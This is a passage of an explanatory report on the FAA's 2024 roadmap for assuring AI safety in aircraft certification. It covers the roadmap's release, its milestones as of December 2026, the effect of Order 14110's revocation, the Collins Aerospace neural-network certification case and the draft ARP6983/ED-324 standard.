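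Staff score the risks by rating individual elements, such as data quality or human involvement in decisions, from 1 to 10, then averaging the ratings within each component. These averages and the AI's role, which ranges from giving advice to choosing a course of action across several systems, determine how rigorous the certification must be. Averaging can hide a serious problem among minor ones. For example, ratings of 2, 2 and 8 give a component score of 4. The FAA limited version 1.0 to uses where the safety stakes are low, which reduces the harm such an error could do and matches the roadmap's advice on where to start.

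The slides present the framework as covering AI software within the FAA that supports aircraft, air traffic management and drones. The roadmap concentrates on aircraft and explicitly excludes using AI to make airspace use more efficient. That exclusion became more noticeable in 2026, when the FAA introduced SMART, an AI-supported system that combines about 200 data streams to identify congestion and suggest schedules. The FAA started using SMART around Washington in September and extended it on 10 November to all 22 centers that control en-route traffic. *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) reported that 24 House Democrats then asked for documents showing that the FAA had validated the system before expanding it. The FAA has said that SMART does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. It is unclear whether the FAA applied the 2024 framework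 to SMART.

### The revocation and its effect

Trump revoked Biden's Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. The new order (Federal Register, 2025) directed his advisers to immediately review all policies, regulations and other actions "taken pursuant to" Biden's order. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those that conflicted with the new policy, where the law allowed.

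Read strictly, the review instruction did not cover the roadmap, because the FAA had written it at REDAC's request rather than under the order. A cautious official might have read the instruction more broadly, since the FAA had described the roadmap as "being developed within" the national framework. It is not known whether the reviewers examined the roadmap.

The policies that replaced Biden's reach the FAA partly through its parent department. DOT's *U.S. Department of Transportation Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) is dated 26 August, though its effective date is still given as "JULY XX, 2026." It lists Order 14179 among its authorities, along with two April 2025 memoranda from the White House budget office on using and buying AI, the July 2025 AI Action Plan, and a later order on "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government." The NETT Council, which Biden had asked to assess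 the need for guidance, now serves as the department's AI governance board.

This policy covers only the department's own use of AI. It expressly excludes products that regulated companies use or develop, so it does not affect a manufacturer seeking approval for a neural network. Even for AI used inside the FAA, the department's chief data and AI officer must delegate approval in line with the FAA's "independent" statutory authorities.

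Certification rests on powers that Congress gave the FAA and on regulations that Biden's order had not changed, so revoking the order did not change what a company with a camera-based landing aid had to show. The FAA's decision to work within existing rules, which Pham had proposed before the order was issued, also made the technical plan less dependent on who was president.

The revocation made the "National Context" section out of date, and its reference on ethics now led to a policy no longer in force. A change of priorities could also affect the staff and money available for the work, although no source shows that this happened. The roadmap was never legally binding, so the FAA's leadership could revise or abandon it under either president without following the process for changing a regulation.

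## Release as Version I and the record of its planned updates

### Signed in July, publicized in August

Published accounts date the roadmap's release to either July or August 2024. Boulter's digital signature is time-stamped 3:48 p.m. on 23 July. The Air Current, an aviation news service, reported that the FAA "quietly released" the document the next day at a meeting for subject matter experts. Pham dated the "first official release" to August and discussed the roadmap that month in a webinar, which RTCA described in *Webinar Taps FAA Chief Scientist for Perspective on Assuring Safety of AI/ML* (2024). Specialists therefore probably had the text from 24 July, and the FAA brought it to a wider audience in August.

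The Air Current found no real surprises in the roadmap. Its reporters wrote that the FAA had "long since ceded leadership in AI to EASA," and they linked EASA's interest in the technology to the priorities of Airbus, its largest customer. They still welcomed the roadmap because it clarified the FAA's position for companies and gave the agency a definite strategy. The training magazine Halldale wrote in *FAA Issues Roadmap for AI Assurance for Safety* that the roadmap came "none too late."

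EASA had forecast when airlines would adopt AI, with fully autonomous airliners arriving around 2050. The FAA's roadmap has no such forecast, but it has several pages of tables that date the agency's own work by calendar quarter. AIN pointed out EASA's forecast but wrongly reported that the FAA gave no timing for any AI-related milestone. The FAA also estimated that internationally harmonized methods for assuring the most critical learned AI "might be possible in three to five years," or between mid-2027 and mid-2029.

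### What "Version I" commits the FAA to

The FAA called the roadmap a "living document" that it "plans to update periodically." Updates were to draw on standards development, research and experience from certification projects. The FAA set no schedule for new versions and named no event that would require one. In September 2024 Pham invited feedback and said the FAA expected its strategy and plans to evolve as it learned from the first projects.

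No second version appears to have come out by December 2026, more than two years after the signature. The FAA did keep meeting with industry, and on 7 August 2025 it held an online "AI/ML Roadmap and Technical Exchange Meeting." A NASA researcher prepared a summary of work on checking AI systems for the meeting, *AI Verification Tools* (Agogino, 2025). There is no public sign of another exchange meeting in 2026.

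The FAA never said how often it would update the roadmap, so it has not missed a deadline. EASA promised to amend its own roadmap every year, but in August 2026 its website still presented the second edition, from 2023. Trump revoked Biden's order, which gave the FAA another reason to revise the text.

### The dated milestones

The FAA described its tables as a summary of "planned and proposed activities," so not every entry is a firm promise. The main entries stood as follows in December 2026. "No public record" means no known public evidence of completion, though the FAA may have done the work.

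| Milestone | FAA's date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Draft policy statement on introducing AI in aircraft certification | Q4 2024 | No public record |
| Draft policy memo on machine learning in airborne systems | Q4 2024 | No public record |
| Staff training on AI safety assurance | Q3 2025 | No public record |
| Research on aberrant behavior | Q4 2025 | No public record of a report for this milestone |
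| Research on system testing | Q4 2025 | Related report in June 2026, with no stated link |
| Certification position papers | Q1 2026 | No public record |
| Research on numerical methods | Q2 2026 | No public record of a report for this milestone |
| Advisory circulars | None | No public record |
| SAE/EUROCAE standard | None | Not done: still a draft in late October |

In the policy statement, the FAA planned to tell applicants to disclose any plan to use AI, in an aircraft system or in preparing their documents, and to discuss a route to certification with the agency early. The memo would list technical considerations as a starting point for those discussions. The FAA had promised only drafts by the end of 2024 and gave no date for final versions, so it could have met the deadline with drafts it never shared outside the agency.

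The FAA's web page *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no open drafts on 28 September 2026. The page covers only current consultations, so there may have been earlier ones, and the FAA keeps its final policies in a separate database. The agency issued an AI policy in the last quarter of 2024, but it was a notice on employees' use of generative AI, not on aircraft certification.

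The tables omit another promise. At the August 2024 webinar, Pham announced that the FAA would release a "Technical Concept Paper in the near future," with guidance on developing machine-learning software and worked examples measured against DO-178C. A year later, three industry engineers compared the American and European approaches in a paper for the European Rotorcraft Forum (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer). *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* cites two EASA concept papers, but its only technical sources from the FAA are the roadmap and a 2014 circular on issue papers, so the FAA had probably not published its concept paper by then.

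The FAA could have trained its own staff without announcing it. The agency had hired several certification specialists with AI experience by the time of the roadmap, and it planned to start a "Community of Practice" in 2024 so that staff with AI projects could help one another.

The research milestones are hard to match with published reports. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, published in June 2026, is relevant to the testing milestone because it covers verification methods. However, the work behind it began almost three years before the roadmap, so it cannot have been commissioned to meet the roadmap's schedule. The GE-led work on the Overarching Properties has a clearer connection to the FAA, since Paul, Prince and colleagues wrote their final report for Pham's own office, but that report does not correspond to a dated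 milestone.

### From one project to a general policy

The position papers and advisory circulars depend on what the FAA learns from issue papers. In an issue paper, the FAA and one applicant work out how a novel feature of one project can be approved. After several issue papers on similar uses of AI, the FAA planned to write a certification position paper stating a stable policy for that use. Once the policy had settled further and foreign regulators had agreed, it would write an advisory circular, which describes an acceptable way for any applicant to comply.

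The best-documented case comes from Collins Aerospace, whose Recommended Cruise Level function suggests an efficient altitude to the pilot. Collins replaced a computationally heavy algorithm with a small neural network. The function only gives advice, so it has design assurance level D. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, the company began by sending the FAA a white paper with three kinds of information:

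- the network's design, its intended use and the conditions in which it would operate
- the training data, how Collins had collected and prepared them, and how it had trained the network
- test results showing that the network met its requirements

The two sides then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the regulations, and the FAA recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper. The paper applies to several of the FAA's technical standard orders, which set minimum performance for types of equipment. Collins got no reduction in the rigor required for the network, even though the network was only one part of a larger system.

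Kyle Ford, a technical fellow at Collins, described the project at a business aviation convention in 2025 (Evans, 2025, *Certifying the Future*). The function offered no new capability because Collins wanted to test the certification path. The company worked directly with the FAA for more than a year, a long time for a simple advisory tool, although a second applicant might move faster now that the FAA has been through the process once.

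Collins also picked one of the easier problems. The roadmap names three uses for the FAA to study: solving equations efficiently, recognizing features of an image, and understanding the surroundings. A cruise-altitude network belongs to the first group. Engineers can run the original algorithm on the ground with any number of inputs and compare its answers with the network's. A network that detects runways in camera images has no such algorithm, so people must establish the right answer for every test image. The Collins paper therefore does little to settle what evidence the landing aid would need.

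This may also explain the lack of position papers. The FAA wanted to base each one on several projects of the same kind, and by September 2025 Bezzecchi and colleagues had described only one approved issue paper in detail. The FAA was working with other companies too, but an issue paper is an agreement with one applicant, and outsiders may never see it.

### A standard still in draft

SAE International calls the industry standard ARP6983, and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. Their joint committee has existed since 2019. According to its slides for the FAA's August 2025 meeting, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), the first issue covers learned AI trained on labeled examples, up to design assurance level C, in aircraft and air traffic systems. The committee left out levels A and B, information security and human factors. It postponed reinforcement learning, in which a program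 learns by trial and error, to a second issue.

The draft's central idea is the "machine learning constituent," which consists of one or more models and the data processing they need to run. Developers take the constituent as a single unit through a W-shaped process similar to EASA's. Before they implement it as ordinary software and hardware under the existing standards, they must make sure the model will perform on the aircraft's equipment as it did after training. Checking software and hardware items individually cannot show this, because each item may be correct while the combination changes the model's output.

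Reviewers submitted about 1,800 comments in SAE's first ballot, which closed on 7 April 2025. In August 2025, the committee still hoped to hold a second ballot in March 2026 and publish in June. In late October 2026, the committee's page on EUROCAE's website, *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The collection of worked examples had been delayed by a year, to June 2027.

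Publication would not settle the matter in the United States. Bezzecchi and colleagues reported that the FAA was concerned about the draft's emphasis on how developers build a model, because it wants to evaluate the finished model itself. In its exchange meetings with industry, the FAA had described six characteristics on which applicants should base their requirements:

- precision: how closely the output agrees with the expected output in the data used to build the model
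- behavior: what the model does within its intended operating conditions and outside them
- expected error: a statistical measure of the error when the model makes predictions
- level of confidence: a statistical assessment of how good the output is
- sensitivity: how much the output changes when an input changes slightly
- data completeness: whether the data cover the whole range of valid inputs

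The applicant would then show that the deployed system meets each requirement. Suppose a network that recommends cruise altitudes has a small average error, but a one-knot change in forecast wind moves its recommendation by 4,000 feet. It would meet a requirement on expected error but fail one on sensitivity. A developer could follow every step of a good process and still produce this network, which supports the FAA's wish to examine the product. But measurements cover only the inputs that somebody tried. Evidence about how the developer chose the data helps justify the belief that the results will hold for other inputs, which the FAA acknowledges in its item on data completeness.

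EASA worried instead about whether the standard would arrive in time for its rulemaking. Both agencies accept DO-178C through their own guidance and would need to do the same for ARP6983. The FAA would probably use one of the advisory circulars that have no date.

### Version I against the committee's three requests

The Aircraft Safety Subcommittee had asked in 2022 for the order in which the FAA would release guidance on three matters. Version I best answers the request about one of them, design assurance levels. The FAA said that its first guidance would address learned neural networks of low criticality and that later guidance would cover progressively more critical systems, up to the most critical. Suppliers therefore know the order, but they cannot tell when the guidance for level C will follow the guidance for level D, because the FAA said only that the timing would depend on experience,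 standards and technology.

Version I has very little on the types and sources of training and test data. The FAA acknowledged that people often cannot understand a training set's properties by inspecting it, and it required designers to deal with bias that affects safety. It also planned a study comparing training methods by the end of 2024, but training methods are a separate matter from data sources. Version I does not specify whether a company may train on simulated runway images or how many real ones it must add, and it gives no date for settling these questions. ARP6983 is due to cover the collection, preparation and quality of data, so the FAA has in effect left much of this request to the standards committee.

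The FAA said that every new version of a retrained model must go through safety assurance, and that the effort should be "sufficient and proportional" to the revision. It gave no method for doing this, and none of the milestones is about updates. Collins spent a year with the FAA on its first version. A supplier that retrains its network every three months cannot do that for each version, so whether its product is practical depends on what "proportional" means. Jean-Guillaume Durand of Joby Aviation, an air-taxi developer, told the 2025 convention that safe updating was "the next big question" and that regulators and industry still had to define a mechanism together. In July 2026 Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* still described safe updating as an open problem.

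### Whether guidance can wait for projects

The FAA gave no dates for the advisory circulars, the industry standard or training in the eventual assurance methods, and companies need dates as well as principles. Bezzecchi and colleagues called for clear interim guidance, including more detailed policy issue papers for common uses of AI. They warned that without agreement between the FAA and EASA, companies would have to certify the same system twice, at a cost that would probably keep machine learning out of aircraft. The three engineers have an interest in the outcome because they work for manufacturers that would bear this cost, but duplicated work is still a real expense.

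Some members of Congress also want the FAA to turn its case-by-case decisions into general policy. A February 2026 bill would require the agency to publish a plan for improving the issue-paper process and creating stable policy on recurring subjects. The provision applies to aircraft certification in general, not only to AI.

The FAA argued in the roadmap that AI methods and their uses vary so much that a single guideline on evidence "might not be feasible, usable, or appropriate," and that nobody yet had enough experience to write a good one. Real projects, it said, show which evidence is informative and what it costs to produce. The moderator of the 2025 convention panel, who had spent 20 years certifying new technology at the FAA, defended this approach as building from concrete examples instead of trying to regulate every possibility in advance.

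EASA's experience suggests that writing the rules first also takes time. It published its first proposed AI regulations in November 2025 and had not responded to the public comments ten months later, according to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. It had also not yet published a second proposal, which would apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation. European companies do at least have a draft to read and criticize.

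The FAA's argument is convincing for advisory circulars, which would be hard to withdraw once companies had designed products around them. It is weaker for data and retraining, where the lack of guidance may discourage the projects that are supposed to supply the experience. Collins was able to spend more than a year on a function that added no new capability, but a small avionics firm might not be. The argument does not apply to the policy statement due in 2024, because the FAA needed no project experience to ask applicants to disclose their use of AI and approach the agency early.
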